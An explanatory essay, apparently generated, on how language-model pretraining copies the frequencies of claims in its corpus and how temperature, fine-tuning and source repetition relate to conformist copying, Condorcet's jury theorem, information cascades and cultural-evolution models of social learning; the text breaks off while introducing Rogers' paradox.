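# When Does Copying the Majority Track the Truth in Language-Model Training Data?

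## What does a language model copy from its training text?

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a passage and computes a probability for every word that could come next. To write, it draws one of those words, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. Developers train the model on a corpus, a body of text that for the largest systems includes much of the public web. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model only predicts the next word of existing documents. Nobody labels those documents as right or wrong, and they contradict one another on many questions.

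Whether a model trained this way gives accurate answers depends partly on how it copies its training text. Long before language models existed, researchers in cultural evolution built mathematical models of how beliefs and habits pass from one individual to another. They have worked out conditions under which a learner who copies the majority, or who copies respected individuals, tends to be right. Applying their results to a language model requires knowing which kind of copying pretraining resembles. For a single question, a perfectly trained model gives each answer in the same proportion as the corpus does. Real models depart from this in several ways, some of them large.

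### Next-word prediction

Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. The average penalty over the corpus is called the cross-entropy loss, and training makes many small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce it.

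In a large corpus, the same opening words appear many times, followed by different words. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups the training data by distinct opening, records how often each token follows it, and splits the loss into two parts. One part is the entropy of those frequencies, which measures the corpus's own unpredictability and which no change to the model can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those frequencies and the model's probabilities, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities after every opening equal the frequencies in the corpus. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the same result as a well-known property of cross-entropy, but adds that limits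 on data, optimisation and model capacity keep any practical system short of the optimum.

Suppose that 1,000 documents give the year in which a certain bridge opened, all in the same words. Of these, 600 print the correct year, 1932, and 400 print 1923. The claim frequency of an answer is its share of the corpus's statements on the question, so the correct year has a claim frequency of 0.60. If the model gives 1932 a probability of q and 1923 the remainder, its average loss on these documents is

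−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, falls to its minimum of 0.673 at q = 0.6, and rises to 0.984 by q = 0.9. A model that was certain of the correct year would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to the year that appears in 400 of the documents. Training therefore moves the model away from certainty even where certainty would be justified. If the two counts were swapped, the loss would be lowest when the model gave the wrong year a probability of 0.60, because the truth of an answer affects the result only through how often people wrote that answer down.

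Small experiments come close to this prediction in some conditions. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied models trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The models gave the right solutions about half of the probability when the errors followed one consistent rule, but the larger models gave them somewhat more when the errors were random.

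### Unbiased and conformist copying

Researchers in cultural evolution call this kind of learning unbiased copying, which means adopting each answer with a probability equal to its frequency, as when someone picks a person at random and believes whatever that person believes. Conformist copying means adopting the most common answer with a probability higher than its frequency. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024) illustrates the difference with table manners. If 60% of people eat with chopsticks, an unbiased newcomer has a 60% chance of adopting them, and a conformist newcomer has a higher chance. When a whole population copies, unbiased copying leaves the frequency of each answer unchanged, while even weak conformist copying eventually brings the initially more common answer to 100%.

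Learners can also give more weight to sources that others defer to, which is called prestige-biased copying. Individual learning means finding an answer through one's own observation, testing or reasoning instead of taking it from others.

The standard formula for conformist copying comes from a 1985 book by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. *Model 5*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural change, sets out the derivation. There are two possible answers, A and B, and each learner looks at three people picked at random. If all three agree, the learner adopts their answer. If they split two to one, an unbiased learner would side with the pair with probability 2/3. The conformist does so with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of conformity and runs from 0 to 1. Let p be the share of people who hold A. Adding up all the possible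 trios gives the share who hold it after one round of copying:

p' = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when A is the majority answer and negative when it is the minority answer, so the rule makes the majority answer more common. With D = 1, the learner takes the majority answer of the three people, and an answer at 0.60 rises to 0.648. This is the sum of the chance that all three people hold A (0.216) and the chance that exactly two do (0.432). Under the same rule, a correct answer that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.352. The formula does not depend on which answer is true. Whether a majority is more likely to be right than a single source depends on how the sources came to make their errors.

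### Temperature as a degree of conformity

A model that had reached the optimum in the bridge example would assign a probability of 0.60 to the correct year. Its output also depends on the sampling temperature T, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token. At T = 1 the program draws from the learned distribution unchanged, as *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) explains, and lower values shift probability towards the likelier tokens. At T = 0 the program in practice always takes the most probable token, according to *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024).

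The effect on a contested question follows from the definition. Internally the model computes a score z for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to e^z. Temperature divides every score by T, which makes the new probability proportional to e^(z/T). That is the old probability raised to the power 1/T. For a question with two possible answers of one token each, dividing by the total gives

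p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Kunst and Mesoudi describe conformist copying among people with a formula of the same shape, x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f), where x is the frequency of a habit and f is the strength of conformity; f = 1 is unbiased copying. Firth, Albery and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour*, use the same exponent in a method for tracing how behaviours spread through animal social networks, and treat an estimate of f reliably above 1 as evidence of conformity. Setting f = 1/T makes the expressions identical. This follows from algebra, so it neither rests on an experiment nor needs one. If a model has matched its corpus, it copies without bias at T = 1, and lowering the temperature below 1 makes its copying conformist.

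| Temperature | Equivalent f | Answer at 0.60 in the corpus | Answer at 0.40 in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| near 0 | no upper limit | 1 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows what happens when most documents are wrong. A correct answer that 40% of documents give becomes rarer as the temperature drops, and near zero the model never produces it. With three or more answers, the most common one may have only a plurality. An answer at 0.40 against two rivals at 0.30 each rises to 0.47 at T = 0.5, and near zero the model always gives it, although most documents give a different answer.

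Boyd and Richerson's rule covers only the mild end of this range. Near an even split, D = 1 multiplies a small lead by 1.5, as does a temperature of two-thirds. *Conformity in mate choice* points out that the rule cannot produce a very steep response near an even split, because it assumes each learner observes only a few people. A model at a temperature near zero behaves more like a learner who has observed the whole population.

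*Mirostat* (2020) derives the same effect of temperature on the exponent for a whole vocabulary whose word frequencies fall off with rank. *A model of grassroots changes in linguistic systems* (2014) also uses a temperature, in a model of how language changes through social contact, but applies it through a logistic curve.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The formula treats an answer as one token, but most answers are longer and can be worded in many ways. Low temperature favours the most common wording, which may not express the most common claim. Suppose that 60% of documents give the correct answer, split evenly among three wordings that each start with a different word, while the other 40% all give the same wrong answer in the same words. At T = 1, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.6. At T = 0.5, that probability falls to 0.43, and near T = 0 the model almost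 always gives the wrong answer.

A model's probabilities can still be informative about meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question at T = 1, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and compared the largest group's share with how often that group was correct. Pretrained-only models were mostly well calibrated when they answered directly. When the largest group held 70% of the samples, for example, it was correct about 70% of the time. It made little difference whether the models answered in a word or a full sentence. This is good evidence that pretraining shapes probabilities over claims as well as over strings. It doesn't show that a model matches the corpus on any particular question, because calibration is averaged over many questions and measured against the correct answers rather than the corpus.

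The frequencies that a model learns to match also depend on the preceding text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) considers training text in which some passages are truthful and the rest give random answers. A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of passage minimizes its loss by matching the overall answer frequencies. If it can distinguish them, it achieves a lower loss by putting all its probability on the true answer in truthful passages and spreading it evenly across the possible answers in the others. With ten possible answers and 60% of passages truthful, the formulas give a lowest achievable loss of 1.44 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. Pretraining therefore rewards the use of any cue that separates reliable passages from unreliable ones, so a model may answer a question differently when it is written in the style of a careful document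 than when it is written in the style of a rumour.

Some of these cues carry over from one question to another. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the pretrained model LLaMA-2-7B was trained further on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting life stories in equal numbers of texts, for example one written like a newspaper and the other like a novel. The model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 64% of test statements, compared with the 50% expected from unbiased copying. The preference persisted when the test statements were written like a novel.

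In another experiment, Li and colleagues attached made-up newspaper names to the texts. For some people, additional biographies supported the version given by one group of newspapers. The model then preferred that group's version for other people too, even though the two groups' versions of those people's biographies appeared equally often. A learner that only followed the frequencies for each question could not do this. The behaviour looks more like prestige-biased copying, in which a source gains prestige by agreeing with the majority. The strength of the effect in pretraining is still unknown, because these experiments used further training on synthetic text and their score counts how often the model prefers one version, not by how much.

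The largest departure from frequency matching comes after pretraining. Developers usually train the model on examples of good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then on judgements of which replies are better, often by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning normally keeps the cross-entropy loss, but training on preferences does not, so the argument for frequency matching no longer applies at that stage. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B, and found that the version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) likewise treats calibration as a natural consequence of cross-entropy that later training can undo.

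The shift is often towards whatever was already common. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises research showing that people who rate replies tend to favour those to which the pretrained model assigned high probability, even among equally correct replies. The paper also notes that the output of some models is more varied than the data they should imitate.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured how concentrated the answers of 105 models are on questions with many valid answers, at a requested temperature of 1. When asked to "Name a tree," the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. Across 96 such questions, the leading answer averaged 63% of replies, compared with the 12% expected if answers were drawn in proportion to general word frequency. The leading answer was also the one with the highest general word frequency in only 14 of the 96 questions.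 General word frequency is a crude stand-in for claim frequency, since "oak" will appear far more often in texts that name a typical tree than its overall count suggests. But the models were also more concentrated than people in 18 of the 20 categories for which human data exist. In open models with published intermediate versions, Parikh traced the largest single step towards the common answers to supervised fine-tuning. This training keeps the cross-entropy loss but moves the model away from the corpus's frequencies and towards those of the new examples.

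Even explicit instructions may fail to restore proportional answers. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models had to choose between two actions according to stated probabilities. When they reasoned before replying, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 each picked the more likely action in all 3,840 replies where the probabilities were unequal, again at a temperature of 1. That behaviour belongs in the bottom row of the table above.

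## When is the majority of sources more likely to be right than a single source?

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published a theorem showing that, under strict conditions, the majority of sources is more likely to be right than any one source. The theorem applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and every source has the same probability p, greater than one half, of giving the correct one. The sources must also not have copied one another or drawn on a common origin, so that their errors are statistically independent. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more accurate as the number of sources grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

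Under these conditions, a model that has matched its corpus answers more accurately at a temperature near zero, which produces conformist copying, than at T = 1, which produces unbiased copying. Unbiased copying is right only about as often as the average source.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

If three independent sources are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, as under Boyd and Richerson's rule at full conformity. Adding two more such sources can change the result only if the first three split two to one and both new sources agree with the minority. The first three have a correct majority of one with probability 0.432, and both new sources are wrong with probability 0.16, which lowers accuracy by 0.069. The first three have a wrong majority of one with probability 0.288, and both new sources are right with probability 0.36, which raises accuracy by 0.104.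 The net effect is a rise of 0.035, to 0.683.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove that this works at every size. When two sources join a group of n = 2m + 1, the majority's accuracy changes by

C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) × (2p − 1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m sources out of n. The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each added pair makes a group of good sources better and a group of bad sources worse. Accuracy approaches 100% because of the law of large numbers. Independent sources behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, and over many tosses the share of correct answers settles close to p. If p is above one half, so in the end is that share.

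In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) calculated how fast this happens. The first two rows below are theirs, and the other two follow by symmetry.

| Accuracy of each source | 11 sources | 51 sources | 101 sources | 1,001 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.753 | 0.926 | 0.979 | almost 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| 0.49 | 0.473 | 0.443 | 0.420 | 0.263 |
| 0.40 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.021 | almost 0 |

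Under Condorcet's premises, and if both answers are equally likely at the outset, no other way of combining the sources does better than taking the majority. Shteingart and colleagues' proof also shows that the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of its lead. With p = 0.6, a lead of one vote gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, whether the count is 1 to 0 or 501 to 500. If the 1,000 documents in the bridge example were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, the majority year's lead of 200 would put the odds above 10^35 to 1. A model that matched the corpus would still give that year a probability of only 0.60, because frequency matching reflects the proportions of the split but not the number of sources.

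That calculation assumes that p is above one half. Goodin and David Estlund pointed out in 2004 that a 60–40 split in a large electorate fits voters who are right 40% of the time as well as it fits voters who are right 60% of the time, so anyone who sees only the counts needs some other reason to think p is above one half.

Real sources also differ in accuracy. The theorem's limit still holds if the average source is better than a coin toss by some fixed margin, but adding weak sources to a small group can make its majority less accurate. If a source that is right 90% of the time is joined by two that are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. A majority of 51 of the weaker sources, without the stronger one, is right 93% of the time. Weighting each source by its reliability would avoid the loss in small groups, if that reliability were known.

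### Questions with many possible answers

Most factual questions have more than two possible answers, and the correct one may have only a plurality. List and Goodin proved that Condorcet's result extends to such questions. Each source only has to be more likely to give the correct answer than to give any particular wrong one. The correct answer is then the one most likely to win a plurality, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of independent sources grows.

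Suppose that each source has a 20% chance of being right and that the errors scatter evenly over 40 wrong answers, so that each wrong answer appears in about 2% of the sources. Among 1,000 sources, about 200 will give the correct answer and about 20 will give each wrong one. Even with 50 sources, where the expected counts are 10 and 1, the correct answer is the most common about 98% of the time. A model that matched this corpus would be right 20% of the time at a sampling temperature of T = 1, 71% of the time at T = 0.5, and almost always near T = 0.

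When the correct answer has a smaller lead over its rivals, it takes more sources for the majority to be reliable. In one of List and Goodin's examples with five options, each voter has a 0.35 probability of choosing the correct answer and a 0.20 probability of choosing its nearest rival. The correct answer wins the plurality 88% of the time with 51 voters and 97% of the time with 101. If three options have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct one wins outright only 49% of the time even with 1,001 voters, though still more often than either rival.

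The result reverses when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 20% of sources are still right, but 25% give the same wrong answer and the rest scatter, that wrong answer becomes more likely to win the plurality as sources are added. So knowing the share of sources that are right helps little unless we also know how the others err. Slips of the pen tend to produce different wrong answers, but a plausible misconception can win even if no source copied another, because the same reasoning leads many people to it.

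### Sources with a common origin

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who have never communicated are not necessarily independent. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a convincing witness lied, many of them will reach the same wrong verdict. Shared concepts and methods have a similar effect. Texts from language models trained on overlapping corpora are likewise not independent.

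Suppose, for example, that the available evidence is good on three-quarters of questions, where each source is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each source is right 30% of the time. Each source is still right 60% of the time overall, as before, and the sources err independently on any one question. A majority of 11 is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. The difference is larger in big groups, because the majority's accuracy cannot rise above 75% however many sources there are. The majority of a large group is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading. On the misleading questions, a majority of 11 is right 8% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is practically never right.

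This is an instance of a general theorem in the encyclopedia's entry. The entry rejects as untenable the conclusion of Condorcet's original version, that the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. Under more realistic premises, larger groups are still more reliable on average, but their reliability is limited by the evidence that their members share.

Statisticians often express such dependence as an effective number of sources. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two sources, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When n sources each give an estimate with the same error variance, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one estimate. For m independent sources it would be 1/m times that variance. Setting the two equal gives

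m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, a group of 1,000 sources is equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and so is a group of a million, because m can never exceed 1/r. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a researcher could easily overlook, makes 1,000 sources equivalent to only about 91 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that when a decision-maker consults dependent sources, the loss of precision can be remarkably large and the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

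In the example with good and misleading evidence, r is the variance of the sources' accuracy across questions (0.03) divided by p(1 − p) (0.24), which is 0.125. Any large group is therefore equivalent to about eight independent sources. This comparison is fairly accurate in this example, since the majority is right 71% of the time with seven independent sources and 73% with nine, compared with at most 75% for the group.

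A majority can also be no more reliable than a single voter. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) analysed voters who each copy an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise rely on their own judgement. Suppose the leader is right 60% of the time, each voter's own judgement is equally good, and each voter copies the leader with probability 0.2. Each voter is then right with probability 0.68 when the leader is right and 0.48, just below one half, when the leader is wrong. The majority of a very large group therefore sides with the leader every time and is right 60% of the time, no more often than one voter alone. Smaller groups do better because chance sometimes lets them overrule a mistaken leader. A majority of 11 voters is right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for 1,001 voters.

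The correlation between any two voters in this example is just 0.04. By the formula, the group should be worth 25 independent voters, whose majority would be right 85% of the time. But the group's actual majority is right less often than the majority in the previous example, where voters had the same average accuracy and a correlation three times as high. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews earlier work by Serguei Kaniovski showing that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation together do not determine how often the majority is right. The effective number of voters is therefore useful as a warning, but it does not guarantee how accurate a majority will be. With the numbers in this example, a large enough group outvotes a mistaken leader only if voters copy the leader less than one time in six.

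People also copy one another, and some never change their minds. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, model a population in which a few members hold fixed opinions and everyone else repeatedly adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen member. If three of the fixed members are right and two are wrong, each of the others is right 60% of the time in the long run. If the others copied only the fixed members, independently of one another, the majority of a large population would almost certainly be right. Because they also copy one another, the majority is right 69% of the time, however large the population, which is about as often as the majority of five independent sources that are each right 60% of the time.

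With 30 fixed members who are right and 20 who are wrong, the figure rises to about 92%, close to what 51 independent sources achieve. Adding originals improves accuracy far more than adding copyists, which hardly helps. Accuracy also depends on the pattern of contacts. In Braha and de Aguiar's 2026 simulations, correlations were stronger and majorities less accurate in networks where a few members have most of the connections than in networks where people mostly interact with their neighbours.

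### Information cascades

Two papers published in 1992 show that careful reasoning about what to copy can produce these failures.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people who choose in turn between neighbouring restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, which may be wrong, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first person's hint favoured A. That hint cancels her own, which leaves the 51% chance, so she also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after. All 100 go to A, although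 the hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Everyone in the queue reasons soundly, but the people behind the second person can't infer her hint from her choice. If she had followed her hint, the third person would have gone to B, and so would the rest. Banerjee concludes that a population can be better off if its first few members have to decide without seeing what others chose.

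Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such a queue settles on the wrong choice. In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt a behaviour, and adopting is initially as likely to be right as wrong. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability p, sees all the earlier decisions but none of the earlier signals, and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

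Suppose that adopting is right and that p = 0.6. The first person follows her signal and adopts with probability 0.6. The second person can infer that signal from her decision. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, he tosses a coin. Both adopt with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48. Both reject with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.28. They make different choices with the remaining probability of 0.24.

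If the first two people made the same choice, the third copies them whatever her own signal is. After two adoptions and a contrary signal, the chance that adopting is right is still 53%, so copying is rational. Because she would copy either way, her decision reveals nothing about her signal. The fourth person is therefore in the same position and also copies, as does everyone after. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two made different choices, their decisions cancel out, and the third person decides as though she were first.

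A wrong cascade thus begins after two people with probability 0.28, after four with probability 0.24 × 0.28, and so on. The terms add up to 0.28/0.76, which agrees with the general formula of Bikhchandani and colleagues, (p − 2)(p − 1)/[2(1 − p + p²)]. A wrong cascade therefore forms about 37% of the time, however long the queue. Cascades also start early, and the chance that none has started after ten people is below 0.1%.

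| Accuracy of each signal | Endless queue | Majority of 3 independent sources | Majority of 11 independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.753 |
| 0.7 | 0.753 | 0.784 | 0.922 |
| 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.896 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 | 0.940 | 0.972 | above 0.999 |

At every level in the table, an endless queue of rational people is less accurate than three people who decide separately. Yet the queue looks far more convincing from outside, because nearly everyone agrees after a cascade, whereas independent people with 60% accurate signals would split about 60–40. When a question is hard for individuals, near-unanimity is a reason to suspect copying.

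Many documents repeat a claim, such as a date, from earlier documents without giving the reason for it, so the next writer sees only the claim. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people likewise see what their predecessors did but not the private signals they acted on. The researchers compare this with a version in which the signals are visible. Errors do not last in that version because the signals keep accumulating, and a long enough run of contrary ones changes everyone's behaviour. By that logic, documents that report their evidence do more to correct a mistake than documents that only state a conclusion.

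The same paper also emphasises that cascades are fragile. Because everyone is relying on the first few decisions, a small amount of new public information can reverse the whole group's decision. A corpus changes more slowly. People who are persuaded by a correction write differently afterwards, but their earlier documents remain, and a model trained on the whole corpus learns from those too.

### Counting documents and counting people

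So far each source has been counted once. But some people repeat themselves more than others, so "the majority" can mean either most individuals or most instances of a behaviour. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen, in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* (2019), give the example of a group of five in which two members perform behaviour A 25 times each and the other three perform behaviour B 10 times each. Most individuals do B, but A accounts for 50 of the 80 instances.

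Let p now stand for the share of individuals who do A, and let r stand for how many times as often each of them is seen doing it as each of the others is seen doing B. The share of instances that are A is then

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If 26% of individuals do A and r = 3, A makes up 51% of instances. In general, when a minority of individuals do A, A still makes up most instances if their share p is between 1/(1 + r) and one half. With r = 10, just over 9% of individuals is enough.

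Morgan and colleagues then let a whole population copy, using the conformist formula that matches temperature, with a strength of 1.5 (equivalent to T = 2/3). They start with 31% of individuals doing A and set r to 1.5. If learners count individuals, 23% do A after one round, and the behaviour eventually dies out. If learners count instances, A appears to have a 40% share, so 36% adopt it. A's share has grown even though it is a minority on either count, and it keeps growing until everyone does A. By then the two counts agree again, and an observer could no longer tell that repetition had decided the outcome.

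Pretraining resembles the learner who counts instances. The cross-entropy loss includes a term for each document that makes a claim, and that term doesn't depend on whether the same author has made the claim elsewhere. In the bridge example, the probabilities that minimize the loss are the same whether 400 people separately wrote 1923 or 400 websites reprinted one news agency's mistake. Under the jury theorem, these two corpora are very different, because the first contains 400 wrong sources and the second contains one.

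Repetition can also make the wrong answer more common in a corpus even when most sources are right. Suppose 100 people have checked the bridge's opening year for themselves, and 70 got it right. Each of the 70 publishes one document, and each of the other 30 publishes three. The corpus then has 70 documents with the right year and 90 with the wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right year a probability of 0.44 and, near T = 0, would almost never produce it.

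This comparison has limits because a model can use cues about where a text comes from to learn what particular sources tend to write, as the experiments by Li and colleagues with invented newspapers suggested. But the training loss does not reward the model for counting each author once when a question comes without such cues. Developers remove duplicate text before training, but this helps more with exact reprints than with a claim that many writers have put into their own words.

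To know how much this matters, we would need to measure directly how often authors repeat factual claims in a training corpus. Morgan and colleagues' examples don't come from training corpora, but some concern text that people post online. In a study of 2.7 million Twitter users, extremist views appeared more common than they were because a small core of very active users shared so many links to extremist pages. Another study, of Amazon reviews of cholesterol and weight-loss treatments, found that people with good results tend to tell more people about them than those with average or poor results. Such reviews would collectively exaggerate a treatment's benefits even if every review were honest and no reviewer had read another's.

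## When does natural selection favour copying the majority?

The jury theorem takes the accuracy of the sources as given. In a real population, most people learned what they know from others, so the accuracy of the majority depends partly on how people learn. Researchers in cultural evolution study this with models in which genes influence whether individuals copy or learn for themselves, and whether their copying is conformist. Individuals whose behaviour suits their surroundings leave more offspring, so the genes behind successful ways of learning spread. In these models, selection generally favours conformist copying when the best behaviour differs between places but stays the same for a long time in each.

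The "right" behaviour in these models is the one that most improves survival, and it need not depend on a true belief. A group that refuses to eat red mushrooms may wrongly believe that all of them are poisonous. If one kind in twenty is deadly and other food is plentiful, selection can still favour people who copy the taboo. The models are therefore relevant to accuracy only where false beliefs lead to harmful behaviour, and a false belief about the year a bridge opened almost never does.

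### Differences between places and changes over time

Boyd and Richerson's 1985 argument for conformity, which Henrich and Boyd summarise in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (1998), depends on migration. In each of two habitats, learning makes the locally best behaviour the more common one, but migrants keep bringing in the behaviour that is best in the other habitat. Someone who copies the majority is less likely to pick up the migrants' behaviour than someone who copies a random neighbour, so genes for conformity spread.

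The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected that this would fail when the environment changes over time. Just after a change, the newly useful behaviour is rare. Conformity strong enough to keep neighbouring groups different would also stop that behaviour from spreading.

Henrich and Boyd tested the objection by simulation. In each generation, individuals first copy members of the previous generation and then look for evidence of their own. They keep the copied behaviour if the evidence is unclear. Some individuals then migrate, and individuals with the wrong behaviour are more likely to die. The 400 gene variants combine 20 levels of reliance on copying with 20 strengths of conformity, from D = 0 (unbiased copying) to D = 1 (taking the majority answer of three people). Almost everyone starts as a pure individual learner.

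In one set of runs, 2% of individuals migrated each generation and personal evidence alone pointed to the right behaviour 84% of the time. When the environment stayed the same in 98% of generations, copying accounted for 67% of learning and D settled just below 1. When it stayed the same in only 70% of generations, copying accounted for only 20% of learning, but D remained above 0.8. Conformity collapsed only when the environment changed in more than about 40% of generations.

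Conformity survives so much change because fast change makes people copy less. If only a fifth of people copy, the other four-fifths learn for themselves and are right at least 84% of the time. Within one generation of a change, at least two-thirds of the population therefore has the right behaviour, and copying the majority is safe again. Tooby's objection applies to populations that mostly copy, and in these simulations such populations evolve only where change is rare.

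Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012), in *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments*, separated the two kinds of variation and reached a less favourable verdict on conformity in changing environments. Their model of variation between places has many sites, each with its own best behaviour, and copiers learn before they migrate. Suppose that a fifth of each generation migrates, that the wrong behaviour halves the chance of survival, and that individual learning always finds the right behaviour but lowers survival by 30%. The model's equations then give these long-run survival rates for populations with a single way of learning:

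| Way of learning | Right before migration | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Individual learning | does not matter, because they learn after moving | 0.70 |
| Unbiased copying | 75% | 0.80 |
| Conformist copying | 100% | 0.90 |

Conformists lose only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, all of it from migration. Unbiased copiers also pick up mistakes that earlier migrants brought with them. More generally, conformists replace individual learners when the loss from individual learning exceeds the migration rate multiplied by the loss from being wrong. The loss from finding out what the majority does must also be small. With the numbers above, conformists take over completely only if it is less than about 5% of their survival. If it is larger, unbiased copiers can persist among the conformists, because they benefit from the accurate majority without having to identify it.

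When the environment changes over time, everyone's copied behaviour becomes wrong at once, so the majority is no guide to the right behaviour. In Nakahashi and colleagues' models of such change, conformity evolves only in a narrow range of conditions, mainly where individual learning reduces fitness moderately. If individual learning reduces fitness by 10% and the wrong behaviour halves survival, individual learners take over completely when the environment changes at least once every six generations. Copying whichever behaviour visibly gives the best results also does well in a changing environment. In the model where the environment varies between places, this strategy never evolves if it reduces fitness more than conformity does.

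*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated individuals who learn from rewards how much weight to give others' choices. They follow the majority less in more variable environments, and in highly variable ones many come to prefer the minority's choice.

Nakahashi and colleagues add that mistakes in learning or copying have much the same effect as migration, because both keep adding a small number of wrong behaviours to a population that is mostly right. Conformity filters these out even if the environment never changes. In text, a misprint in a few documents resembles a wrong behaviour brought in by a migrant, and favouring the most common answer removes it. A new discovery resembles a change in the environment, because it makes most existing documents wrong at once.

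Conformity can also help larger groups more than smaller ones. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (2025) simulates groups of unequal size that live together but need different behaviours. Conformist copying works well for the larger group because its members are most of the people anyone observes. For the smaller group, it has no advantage over unbiased copying, and both rules often lead to the wrong behaviour. The same problem arises in a corpus when the correct answer depends on where the reader lives and most documents come from somewhere else.

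### More than two options

Most of the early models allow only two behaviours, so the right one must have more than half of the population before conformity helps it. Nakahashi and colleagues extend the majority-of-three rule to n behaviours by letting a learner who sees three different ones pick one of them at random. If a share p of the population has the right behaviour and the rest divide evenly among the wrong ones, the share after one round of copying is

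p[1 + (1 − p)(np − 1)/(n − 1)]

This is larger than p whenever p exceeds 1/n. A right behaviour at 0.40 falls to 0.352 with two options, but rises to 0.448 with four and to 0.48 with ten. If a single wrong behaviour accounts for nearly all of the other 0.60, the right one falls to about 0.352 however many options there are. In the evolutionary model, most of the advantage to conformity comes from increasing the options from two to four, and options beyond about eight make little difference.

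When everyone conforms, the variant that starts out most popular takes over, even if there are more than two variants. *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordinal traits* (Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues, 2024) summarises this result from earlier work by Kaleda Denton and others. The paper's own simulations show an exception for traits that lie on a scale, such as the time people spend on a task. If learners prefer values close to many others, conformity can preserve considerable variety for many generations.

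### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population without making it better off. In an example population, the right behaviour earns 1 and the wrong behaviour earns 0.5. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but learning it reduces their earnings by 0.3, to 0.7. Copiers avoid this loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. The environment changes once every ten generations on average, and each change makes all of the previous generation's behaviour wrong.

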